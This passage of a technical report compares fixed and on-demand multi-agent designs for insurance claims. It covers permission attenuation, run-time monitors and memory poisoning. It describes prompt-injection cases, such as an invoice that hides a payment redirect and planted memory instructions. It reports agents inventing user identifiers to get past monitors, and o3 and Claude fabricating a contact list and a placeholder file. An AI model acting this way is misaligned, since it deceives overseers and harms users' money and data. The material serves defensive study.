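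Sandhu's method creates one representative child of each permitted type for each parent, repeats this for the children, and then ignores all further creation. Suppose the deployer in Design B may create a reader, a photo examiner, a policy checker and a payment agent, none of which may create anything. Five subjects represent the deployer and all 1,600 instances it creates in a day. If the examiner may also create a reader, the number rises to six. If a reader could create a deployer, the table would have a loop and the method would no longer apply. Sandhu's *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates* (1992) covers such tables, for which the question is undecidable in general.

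In *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, Rajkumar and Sandhu found a similar result for a later model of access control. The question remains decidable even when a system can create objects without limit, provided each attribute has only finitely many possible values. Restricting the rules of creation, without forbidding it, can therefore be enough to make questions about who can obtain which right decidable.

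### What the theory leaves out

Sandhu assumes the worst case, in which all subjects cooperate to spread rights. This assumption suits language models well because the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on an agent behaving sensibly. It holds even if an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in a customer's document, an attack known as prompt injection.

However, the guarantee covers only which agents have which rights. The payment agent can still send money to the wrong account without any right leaking. An agent without the payment tool can also message one that has it to ask for a transfer. If the second agent complies, the money moves but the access matrix stays the same. A cautious reviewer could assume that any message between agents might pass on a right, but in most systems nearly every agent would then appear able to do nearly everything.

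Types are also less informative for agents than they are in Sandhu's model. All photo examiners have the same tools, so a reviewer can check the permissions of all of them by checking one. But their behaviour can differ if the deployer writes new instructions for each claim, so checking one examiner's behaviour is not enough.

Finally, the theory assumes that rights change only through the listed commands, which is true only if the harness prevents all other changes. Where agents share files and stored credentials, as in Claude Managed Agents, a matrix with a separate row for each agent could show boundaries that the software doesn't enforce.

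### Ada's ban on new tasks

The programming language Ada, which is common in aerospace, lets a program run several "tasks" at the same time and create more as it runs. Some engineers forbid that creation altogether by using the Ravenscar profile, a restricted version of these features for software that must meet strict deadlines. A workshop drew up the profile in 1997, and it joined the language standard with the 2005 revision.

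Under the profile, a program declares all its tasks at the outermost level, so the full set is known before the program starts. Tasks cannot create other tasks, and they are not supposed to end. The program cannot abort a task or change its priority. Tasks exchange data through shared objects with simple rules for waiting, and they cannot call one another directly.

These limits let engineers calculate the longest time that each task could take to respond. Leaving aside the time a task spends waiting for shared data, the calculation is:

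R = C + the sum of ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all more urgent tasks j

Here R is the response time, C is the task's own running time, and each more urgent task j runs for Cⱼ once every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a task needs 4 milliseconds and has a deadline of 15, and the only more urgent task runs for 2 milliseconds in every 10. The response time is 6 milliseconds. If the program could start a second such task that runs for 5 milliseconds in every 10, the response time would rise to 18, past the deadline. The sum includes a term for every more urgent task, so engineers can rely on the result only if they know about all of them. The restrictions also allow the run-time system, the software that manages the tasks, to be smaller and so easier to certify.

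A Ravenscar program can meet all its deadlines and still calculate the wrong altitude, so the proof of timing is only one part of a safety case. The proof also needs an upper limit on how long each task runs. Language-model agents have no natural limit, but a harness can impose one, even when it creates agents on demand. AOrchestra, for example, limits attempts and steps so that its subagents can never take more than 500 steps on a question. Its builders know this before the run, even though they don't know which agents the orchestrator will create. A limit on steps is weaker than a deadline, because a single step can take any amount of time unless the harness limits that too.

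### Checking before the run or during it

Limits on permissions and steps don't determine what the agents will do within them. To check that in advance, a reviewer needs a plan to examine. Dantas and colleagues compare static methods, which check a plan or workflow before it runs, with run-time monitors, which check actions as they come up.

Static methods work on a finite graph of steps laid out beforehand. In Design A, a checker could follow every path from intake to payment and confirm that none skips assessment. If the graph passes, no run that follows it can skip assessment. According to Dantas and colleagues, a static checker called AgentProof can examine graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a trial on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27%, and 55% failed a rule about human checkpoints. Builders can evidently miss basic faults even in a workflow they laid out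 in advance, so a fixed design is an advantage only if someone runs the checks.

In Design B, no such graph exists until the deployer has read the claim, and the deployer may change its plan as results come in. A run-time monitor can still work here because it checks each action just before the agent carries it out. A monitor called AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. But monitors cannot check steps the model has not yet produced. Suppose a monitor allows an agent to send a customer a letter accepting a claim, then blocks the payment two steps later because the policy had lapsed. The monitor applied its rules correctly both times, but the insurer has now promised money it doesn't owe.

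Blocking an action also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a safe way to finish its task. In Dantas and colleagues' experiment with simulated customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often invented user identifiers to get past the checks. The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so stronger models might do much better. Another system, Agent-C, makes the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

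None of the 38 studies checked whole plans and also handled open-ended, changing plans at scale. VeriGuard came closest. It proves properties of a policy in advance and uses the policy to filter actions during the run, but the policy has to be finite and written beforehand. The survey is incomplete and may have missed work that got further. One person did the main screening, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the original had missed. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of their nine main claims, including those about AgentProof and the 94% experiment.

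Both kinds of check depend on someone having written the right rule. In one test the survey cites, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid code 96.1% of the time but had the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones are probably far better at this. Even a perfect translator would need more detail about what the insurer wants, because "pay valid claims promptly" doesn't define "valid" or "promptly".

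Having several agents makes static checking harder in either design. If three agents each have 1,000 possible states, the group has a billion. No general algorithm can answer some questions about groups, such as whether certain agents could together force a particular outcome when each remembers everything it has seen but cannot observe the others' internal states. Dantas and colleagues consider these conditions realistic for language-model agents. The problem can arise in a fixed pool of three, so forbidding the creation of new agents doesn't make every question about a system decidable. The two multi-agent studies in the survey avoided the difficulty by modelling the whole system as a single machine.

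Some on-demand systems produce a plan before they create any agents. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, for example, the plan is a script, which a static checker could in principle read before the run starts. Dantas and colleagues also suggest verifying plan templates once, so that the proof covers every plan built from them. They list this as a direction for research, and none of the studies they reviewed had shown it working at scale.

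### What the insurer can certify in Design B

The insurer cannot inspect tomorrow's agents today, but it can certify the deployer, the templates and the rules of creation.

The deployer is easier to certify if it follows fixed rules, as in the database-conversion system, because testers can check that equivalent tasks get equivalent agents. If the deployer is a language model, tests can show that it rarely requests an unsuitable agent, but not that it never will. The insurer can add a small piece of ordinary code that checks each of the model's requests before the agent starts, and certify that this code refuses any request that breaks the rules.

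A template can go through the same review as a standing agent. Testers can run it on old claims for as long as they like. The approval applies to one version, so the deployer must use only that version.

The rules for creating agents should state which templates may create which others, how many agents may work on a claim, and whether the deployer may alter a template's tools. Suppose the insurer approves six templates with fixed tools, allows only the deployer to create agents, and sets a limit of four agents per claim. These rules allow 209 possible teams, compared with the 281 trillion combinations of permissions for four unrestricted agents. A program can check all 209 for forbidden combinations. Testing each team on 300 old claims would take 62,700 runs, which is expensive but possible.

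These checks still don't cover the instructions that the deployer writes for each claim. The insurer could narrow this gap by letting the deployer fill in only a few fields, such as the claim number and the documents to read, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes on-demand creation attractive. If none of the six templates was a translator, the claim for the bicycle stolen abroad would have to go to a member of staff or wait until someone had written and tested a translator template.

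## What should a newly created agent be allowed to do?

A new agent should have only the rights its task requires. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, and Saltzer and Schroeder set it out for ordinary computer systems in 1975. Both designs tend to violate it. An agent in a fixed pool needs rights for every task its role might bring, so it has many that it rarely uses. An agent created on demand often starts with all of its parent's rights, because copying them is easier than choosing a subset.

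### Unused rights and inherited rights

A test with invented office tasks gives a rough idea of how many permissions go unused. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 tasks written for a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. On the 100 tasks reserved for testing, a department's standing role had about 11 of the 15 permissions on average, while a classifier that judged each task separately granted between two and three. The classifier sometimes granted too many permissions and sometimes too few, but these mistakes were too rare to explain the gap.

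An agent's unused rights become dangerous when an attacker uses hostile text to take over the agent, because the attacker can then use all of them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists Claude Code's scheduled routines among the places where risk concentrates, since a routine runs unattended with every credential the user has connected. A routine meant only to summarise bug reports each morning could therefore also send email if the user had connected a mail account.

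The gap is smaller when roles are narrow. Noyan's roles cover whole departments, whereas Design A's payment agent has one powerful tool and uses it on almost every approved claim. The insurer could also limit that standing agent's rights to the task at hand by giving it a new permission for each claim, valid only for one customer's account.

Agents created on demand mostly have the opposite problem. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent gets nearly all the tools of the main conversation unless its definition lists fewer. OpenAI's Multi-agent interface, as described earlier, doesn't narrow the set at all. If Design B's photo examiner got the payment tool either way, its short life would offer little protection, because it would still read any hostile instructions in the customer's files.

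### The confused deputy

Taking the payment tool away from the examiner isn't enough if the examiner can get another agent to pay. Hardy called this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988. A program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none, because the program can't identify whose request it is carrying out. Language models are especially prone to this because they receive data and instructions as the same kind of text.

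Suppose an invoice in Design A contains a hidden instruction to send $9,000 to a different account. The intake agent, which has no right to pay anyone, copies the instruction into its record, and the payment agent acts on it.

When agents are created on demand, an agent may be able to use a tool it doesn't have by creating another agent that has it. Suppose the photo examiner may start new agents, and the stored payment template includes the payment tool. If the harness gives each child whatever its template lists, without checking the parent's rights, the examiner can start a payment agent and tell it whom to pay. Claude Code allows something similar, since a subagent's definition can connect it to external tool servers that the main conversation can't reach. Anthropic presents this as a way to keep tool descriptions from filling up the main agent's context, which is a sensible reason, but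 it also lets the main agent use those tools by delegating work to the subagent.

### The attenuation rule

Attenuation prevents an agent from creating a deputy with more rights than its own. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give an exact version of the rule. Their system is a monitor, made of ordinary code outside the language model, that checks every action that moves data and every request to create an agent. A grant names its holder and lists a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may handle, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and the remaining delegation depth. It also records whether someone has revoked it. A parent may give a child a grant only if all five of these conditions are true:

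- purpose(child) is the same as purpose(parent) or a branch of it
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Purposes are written like folder paths, so "claim-381/payment" is a branch of "claim-381". A parent with a depth of zero can't create other agents.

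The table applies the rule to the burst pipe. The deployer asks for a payment agent twice, with one difference between the requests.

| | Deployer's own grant | Request accepted | Request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | claim-381 | claim-381/payment | claim-381/payment |
| Data labels | invoice, photographs, policy, approved sum, bank details | approved sum, bank details | approved sum, bank details |
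| Operations | read, write, pay, create agents | read, pay | read, pay |
| Destinations | claim file, customer's account | customer's account | customer's account, plumber's account |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor refuses the second request because the deployer has no right to pay the plumber. The deployer may have made the request because the invoice included a request for direct payment, but the monitor refuses regardless of the reason, before the payment agent is created. If the insurer wants to pay plumbers directly, someone with the authority to widen the deployer's grant has to do so first. The accepted payment agent has a depth of zero, so it can't create agents of its own.

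Attenuation only sets an upper limit on a child's permissions. A payment agent with all of the deployer's labels, operations and destinations would also satisfy it, as long as its depth was smaller. A deployer that copies nearly all its permissions to every child therefore satisfies attenuation but not least privilege.

Because the rule lets a parent pass on only the rights it has, the deployer must have every right that any of its children will need. In Design B, the deployer has the right to pay only so that it can pass it on, but it is also the first agent to read the customer's claim. If hostile text took it over, it could pay the customer's account before anyone had assessed the claim. No agent in Design A needs such broad rights. The insurer could reduce the risk by making the deployer ordinary code, or by using a monitor that, unlike DelegateGuard, separates the right to use a tool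 from the right to pass it on.

### How much DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows, each with hostile instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, respectively. The monitor blocked every attempt. The researchers point out that this mainly confirms that the code follows its rule, because every attack asked for something outside the grant. Current models may well resist more of these instructions, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on whether the model resists.

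A harder set of 26 attacks included many that stayed within the permissions the agents had been granted. Eighteen of the attacks leaked data without any checks, and three did with DelegateGuard. A plain list of permitted destinations for each workflow also let three through. In ten other cases, an agent sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination or acted after someone had cancelled its task. The list allowed all ten, while DelegateGuard allowed none. A simple list may therefore provide most of the protection against leaks for a fixed pool with stable workflows.

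Tran-Truong and colleagues also changed the grant at the top of the tree without changing the monitor. When they added one external web address to the grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Most of the other mistakes they introduced, such as extra data labels or a greater delegation depth, either made no difference or blocked legitimate work. The safety of the whole tree can therefore depend on one line in the first grant, which has to be set correctly by a person or an organisation's policy.

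### L3M

L3M, an agent harness from Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026), applies attenuation to a whole tree of agents and backs parts of it with proofs. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each right the agent has been granted, and any operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token. The harness doesn't show the model tools for which its agent has no token.

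If a parent agent requests a child with wider rights than its own, L3M refuses the whole request instead of trimming the child's rights to fit. Trimming would start an agent whose rights don't match its instructions. For example, a payment agent could be told to pay a plumber but lack permission to do so, and it might then stop, pay the customer instead or look for a way around the limit. A refusal makes the parent reconsider before the child starts.

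The right to create agents has three levels in L3M. An agent with "off" can't create any. An agent with "drive" can create children that end when the call that started them returns, and one with "persist" can create children that keep running after it returns. Design B's deployer would need only "drive", since each of its agents ends after returning a result. The four agents it creates would need "off".

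Computing budgets work like loans. L3M counts the budget in calls to the model, and a parent lends part of its own to each child. Suppose the insurer allows 100 calls for a claim. The deployer lends 20 to each of its four agents and has 20 left, so L3M would refuse a loan of 30 to a fifth. If the photo examiner could create helpers, it would have to lend from its own 20. For one batch of loans, the rule is:

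the sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit

Creating more agents therefore divides the budget without enlarging it. A limit on steps per agent is weaker, because total steps grow with every new agent unless something else limits how many are created. The loans still don't determine the cost in money, since one call can be much longer than another. An agent that starts without a limit can spend as much as its owner will pay for.

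The proofs cover individual checks in the running code. The table lists four of them.

| Guarantee | What Lean has checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A child's grant stays within its parent's | The check made when the child starts | Grants that a person widens later |
| Every descendant stays within the first agent's grant | All records of grants that agents can write, with an allowance for each ancestor's own code branches and mail | Grants that a person widens later |
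| No agent receives a token outside its grant | The creation of tokens at the start | That no code can forge a token, which the build process enforces without a proof |
| A tree can't spend more than its first agent's budget | One batch of loans | Later loans and repayments |

The second row includes the allowance because the simpler claim is false. A child gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues found a counterexample only one level down the tree, but someone reading a design document could easily have missed it.

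The guarantees also depend on assumptions that Eisenach and colleagues don't prove. They trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, several other programs and the model provider. They argue, but don't prove, that the separate checks together make the system safe. The strongest grant allows commands to run outside any sandbox, and the confinement argument doesn't cover those commands. The guarantees also don't prevent the person who writes the first grant from choosing badly.

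Narrow rights also reduce performance. On 37 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when agents could run shell commands without review. It solved 27.0% when they could use only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose reach a token had limited in advance. Claude Code with its permission checks switched off solved 59.5%. Some of the gap between L3M and Claude Code exists because L3M is new and its developers haven't tuned it, so the drop within L3M is better evidence of the restriction's effect.

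### Who chooses the narrow grant?

The insurer's staff can choose agents' rights by hand in Design A, which has only three agents, and in Design B if it uses a handful of templates. If the deployer instead writes a new role for each claim, something has to choose up to 1,600 grants a day.

Noyan's September 2026 experiment tested whether a classifier can predict which permissions a task needs from its description alone. In the full system, an agent gets a permission only if its department's role includes it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination of permissions. Noyan compared three classifiers on 100 of the 600 tasks. The simplest was a traditional statistical method based on word frequencies. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, with six examples in its prompt. The third was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and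 older language model that Noyan trained on the other 500 tasks.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

An unneeded permission gives an attacker more ways to do harm, while a missing one stops the task or sends it to a person. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security because it grants fewer permissions. But if its error rate carried over to the insurer's 1,600 agents, every day 336 of them would lack a permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a classifier was fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and average precision was at least 90%. No classifier met both conditions at any setting.

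Noyan's main result is that the role limits and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the "attack surface", compared with 27.9% for the role limits alone. Here the attack surface is the sum of all permissions, with riskier ones counting up to three times as much. Removing a permission that a task needs also counts as a reduction, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

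Noyan's test used only 100 tasks, all of them synthetic. With so few tasks, a measured error rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The test also used Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, and a stronger one might make fewer errors of both kinds.

However, a better classifier might not help much with some of the errors. A quarter of the unneeded grants were for a single permission, reading the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan suggests splitting such permissions. The insurer would face the same problem if "look up policies" covered both this customer's policy and everyone else's. A misleading task description can also cause the classifier to make mistakes, leaving only the role limits and the forbidden combinations to restrict the agent's permissions.

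### Training the parent to choose

The parent agent could instead learn which permissions to grant. *ClawArena-Team* is a benchmark in which a main agent creates subagents and decides which tools and files each one gets. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) reports an attempt to train models to make these decisions. Training examples are hard to find because a log of a successful run shows which files a subagent opened, but not which ones it needed.

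The researchers took their examples from skills because these stored instructions often specify the tools and files for each step of a job. The model GLM-5.2 wrote a task and a detailed procedure from each skill. An agent then followed the procedure to carry out the task, delegating steps and setting permissions for each. A separate judging step discarded runs that failed, broke their access limits or looked unnatural, leaving 2,871 of 4,413. The researchers removed the procedures before training, so the trained models had to work out the permissions from the task.

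| Model | Tasks completed, before / after | Precision of tool grants, before / after | Precision of file grants, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 45.0% / 56.6% | 59.9% / 73.3% | 35.4% / 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.8% / 45.0% | 48.1% / 57.3% | 21.7% / 43.9% |

Precision is roughly the share of the granted access that the subtask needed. In one task about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave its image analyst a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave its analyst the two satellite images, one data file and a tool for reading them. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four.

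Training on general examples of teamwork or tool use didn't have this effect. Training the larger model on two public datasets of that kind lowered the precision of its file grants from 35.4% to 22.4% with one and 24.1% with the other. Learning to delegate apparently isn't enough to make a model careful with permissions.

Even after training, about two fifths of the larger model's file access was unnecessary by this measure. Both models are fairly small, and the benchmark results don't show how the trained models would grant access when exposed to hostile text designed to influence them. Relying on the parent's judgement alone would be risky because the parent often reads the same untrusted material as its children. It is safer to let the parent choose within limits that ordinary code enforces, as in L3M. The trained parent would then reduce unnecessary access, and its mistakes could not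 grant access beyond those limits.

### When parent and child settings conflict

Products in use today don't follow attenuation consistently. Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine when an agent must ask a person before acting. In "plan" mode it proposes changes before making them. In "accept edits" mode it can edit files in its working folder without asking. In "auto" mode a classifier reviews riskier actions, and in "bypass" mode nearly everything goes ahead. A subagent's definition can name its own mode, which may differ from that of the main session. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation resolves the conflict like this, leaving aside a few special cases:

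| Main session's mode | Mode the subagent runs in |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, whatever its definition names |
| Accept edits, auto or bypass | The main session's mode, whatever its definition names |
| Default, or "don't ask" (which denies anything that needs approval) | The mode its definition names, except bypass |

Only the first row works as attenuation would suggest. In Anthropic's example, a subagent set to "accept edits" stays in plan mode when the main session is in plan mode, so the main agent can't avoid a review of its plan by delegating the work.

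In the second row, the main agent's looser permissions override the subagent's stricter ones. If a user defines a reviewer that has to ask before it changes anything, then starts a session in bypass mode, the reviewer no longer asks. Anthropic warns that a subagent may behave in a less constrained way than the main agent and that inheriting this mode gives it "full, autonomous system access". In the third row, the subagent can have looser permissions than the main agent, so it may edit freely even when the main agent has to ask before each edit. Before version 2.1.267, there was no exception for bypass mode.

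In Codex too, a parent agent's permissive settings can override a subagent's stricter ones, because the user's choices during a session take priority over the subagent's own configuration file. According to OpenAI's June documentation, these choices include the `--yolo` option, which skips approval prompts. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, however, an action that needs a new approval fails, and the parent receives the error.

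Leaving tools out of a subagent's definition restricts it more dependably than choosing a strict mode, because a subagent that has only tools for reading and searching can't edit files in any mode. Claude Code also applies explicit "deny" rules even in bypass mode. But the settings can interact unexpectedly. For example, turning on a subagent's persistent memory automatically gives it tools for writing and editing files. Claude Code enforces a list of the types of subagent the main agent may create, but ignores such a list in a subagent's definition. An insurer that wanted a fixed table of which agents may create which others, as in Sandhu's model, would have to enforce it some other way.

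Permissions can also spread from a subagent to the agent that created it. When a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that permission to the whole session, including the main conversation. The user may have meant to allow it only for a small, well-defined subtask.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, even when those permissions are perfectly chosen. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for leaks. Their monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels, and where the data are going, but it ignores the content and the amount. If it allows harmless messages to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow messages that contain secrets, because it cannot distinguish between them. All three leaks in the set of 26 attacks happened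 this way, through public comments on a code repository. A monitor that searched the content for secrets stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

The accepted payment grant has the same weakness. It permits the payment agent to send $40,000 instead of $400 to the customer's account, because both the operation and the destination are allowed. A spending limit would catch that error, but no permission rule can determine whether $400 is a fair price for this repair. Eisenach and colleagues likewise say that L3M's proofs don't show that a permitted change to a program is correct.

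Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The software developer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Noyan wrote three rules against risky pairs, one of which removes web access from an agent that can also read the database. The rules removed nothing from the grants that RoBERTa-large chose, because those were already narrow. When applied to whole department roles, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one right in the forbidden pair. Such rules therefore interfere little with legitimate work when each task has its own small grant, but much more when a standing role has to cover everything. For broad roles, Noyan proposes checking during the run, when an agent tries to use the second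 right in a pair, but hasn't tested this.

A rule about pairs also misses a combination split between two agents. One agent might read private source code and have no network access, while another searches the web and can't see the code. Each grant looks safe on its own, but the first agent can put a secret in its question to the second. Eisenach and colleagues suggest limiting what passes between them. If the first agent's messages always total exactly k bytes, the second can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends out. With 100 bytes the limit is 800 bits, far too little for a whole program but plenty for a password. The calculation assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as shared files or the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

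The same idea can keep hostile instructions out. In another pattern from L3M, a small program creates a new agent with no access to the parent's files or the network, gives it an untrusted web page and asks it one question. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer and then discards the agent. Instructions in the page may take over that agent, but they can influence the parent only through which of those answers it gets. On-demand creation suits this pattern well because each page gets a reader with no memory of the last one. A fixed pool could do the same by wiping a standing reader's memory after every page. The insurer could also make its invoice reader return just a policy number, a date and an amount, each in a fixed format. A hidden instruction to pay someone else would then no longer reach the payment agent, but a false amount still could.

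## How does a fault in one agent reach the others?

A fault can be a mistake, such as a misread amount, or a hostile instruction that an agent picked up from something it read. It reaches other agents through whatever they share with the faulty one. In a fixed pool, that mostly means messages, files and saved memory. When agents are created on demand, a fault can also spread through the context a parent passes to its child, or through a stored template, which shapes every instance started from it. But a new agent has no past of its own, so it can't have built up errors over months of work.

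### Faults that build up in a long-lived agent

An agent with a memory can get worse without any attack. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 simulations of 50 to 200 work sessions each, using ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy generally fell over time because agents lost details when they summarised their history, confused similar facts, and kept using outdated values. Some also lost stored facts when a different model took over maintaining their memory. If the insurer's assessment agent kept notes, it might apply last year's excess to a new claim or mix up two customers on the same street. Its answers would read as well as before, so staff could easily miss the decline.

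Hostile instructions can also persist in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference could leak every later one. The researchers put a single hostile passage into one tool result and followed the agent through its later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable.

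Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the passage can resurface. In "persistence", the agent retrieves the entry it originally stored. In "propagation", it acts on the instruction and records what it did, which creates more entries containing the instruction, so deleting the original entry no longer removes it.

Every task in MemoryDojo starts with an empty context window, to which the harness adds whatever the memory system retrieves, so the agent in each session is much like a newly created one. Creating a new agent for every task does little to stop a fault from spreading if all the agents read and write the same memory.

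Models differ widely in how easily they store false memories. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make assistants remember invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 that were meant to change its actions. In one set-up, the complete attack, from planting the memory to influencing a later conversation, worked in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model.

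Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tried to plant instructions in the memory of two widely used harnesses. On average, they succeeded in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and 66.9% on Claude Code. The success rates in later sessions were 55.5% for OpenClaw and 81.7% for Claude Code. A warning in the agent's prompt often kept instructions out of memory but helped little once an instruction was stored. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that truncating or summarising the memory doesn't reliably remove stored instructions.

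Shared files can also preserve a fault. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers and memories but share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it contained the contacts, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The four agents ran on different models, but this didn't prevent the spread. New agents would still have found the file, even without false memories of the list.

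### What a fresh start doesn't fix

Long tasks can also fail because each step depends on earlier ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% when the agent kept its full history and by about 50% when the harness shortened it. Clearing an agent's context can therefore make it less reliable if later steps depend on the information removed. AOrchestra's subagents did best when the orchestrator selected the relevant history for them, so a fresh context probably helps only if the parent passes on the right facts.

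The parent can get this wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where the error began in each of 95 failed runs. Most of the runs came from two systems: Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of specialists for each task.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs examined | 29 | 59 |
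| Manager gave the team the wrong task | 0% | 20% |
| Error began with an invented fact or result | 7% | 39% |
| Something in the run contradicted the error before the failure | 90% | 64% |
| An agent, tool or check flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from the error to the failure | 18 | 5 |

In a fifth of CaptainAgent's failures, the specialists never received the user's actual question. Any system that writes a new assignment for every team seems to run this risk, but the comparison with Magentic-One is weak evidence of how large it is. The two systems worked on different sets of tasks, and Magentic-One's runs were much longer. More than half of Magentic-One's failures ended with the harness supplying an answer that no agent had given, after a content filter had stopped the orchestrator. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show which system fails more often. Claude,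 a language model, classified the failures, and no person has yet checked a sample of its classifications.

Neither team fully removed the original error in any of the 95 runs. When Magentic-One's orchestrator detected that it was in a loop, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Replacing a failed agent with a new one on the same assignment has the same problem.

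How far a mistake spreads also depends on which agents read each other's work. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error moved through chains of agents one step at a time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams made about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. It also found that teams with a verification step contained errors better than groups of independent agents. A builder can add such a step to a fixed pool or to a system that creates agents on demand.

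### Bad templates

A fault in a template affects every instance started from it, even if each instance has a clean context and exists for only a minute. Many builders download parts of their templates, especially skills, from public registries. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of its contents. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, cite a much lower rate of about 0.16%, or 157 confirmed cases among 98,380 skills from community registries. The rate evidently depends a lot on the source and on what counts as malicious.

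Bad instructions are at least as harmful in a fixed pool as in agents created on demand. If someone tampered with the instructions of Design A's assessment agent, or with a template that Design B used once per claim, all 400 claims a day would be affected, whether one agent handled them or 400 did. Correcting the template protects every agent created afterwards, but a standing agent may also need its memory cleaned, because it could have saved conclusions it reached under the bad instructions.

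### How a child inherits its parent's faults

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) is the most detailed study of faults passing from parent to child agents. It assumes that an attacker has already taken over one agent and examines how far the damage can spread.

In this model, every agent except the main one has exactly one parent. Each child gets a role, a set of powers, a memory mode and a lifespan. The role determines which tools the child may use. The powers include creating and ending other agents, sending messages and talking to the user. A child can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it or none. Its lifespan is either "one-time", for a single bounded task, or "persistent".

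Cai and colleagues also separate "session-based" agents, which converse over many turns, from "task-oriented" agents, which start from a prepared prompt, do one job and return the result. Design B's photo examiner would be a one-time, task-oriented agent with part of the deployer's memory.

A secure system has to follow three rules:

- **Memory:** a child has at most the memory that its mode allows. With partial inheritance, this is the part its parent selected.
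- **Resources:** a child can use only the tools assigned to its role.
- **Termination:** an agent can end only its own direct children, except that the main agent can end any agent.

The memory rule doesn't make full inheritance safe. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, a hostile instruction in the main agent's memory is copied to all of that agent's descendants. With partial inheritance, the instruction spreads only if it is in the part that the parent passes on.

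### The tests on OpenClaw

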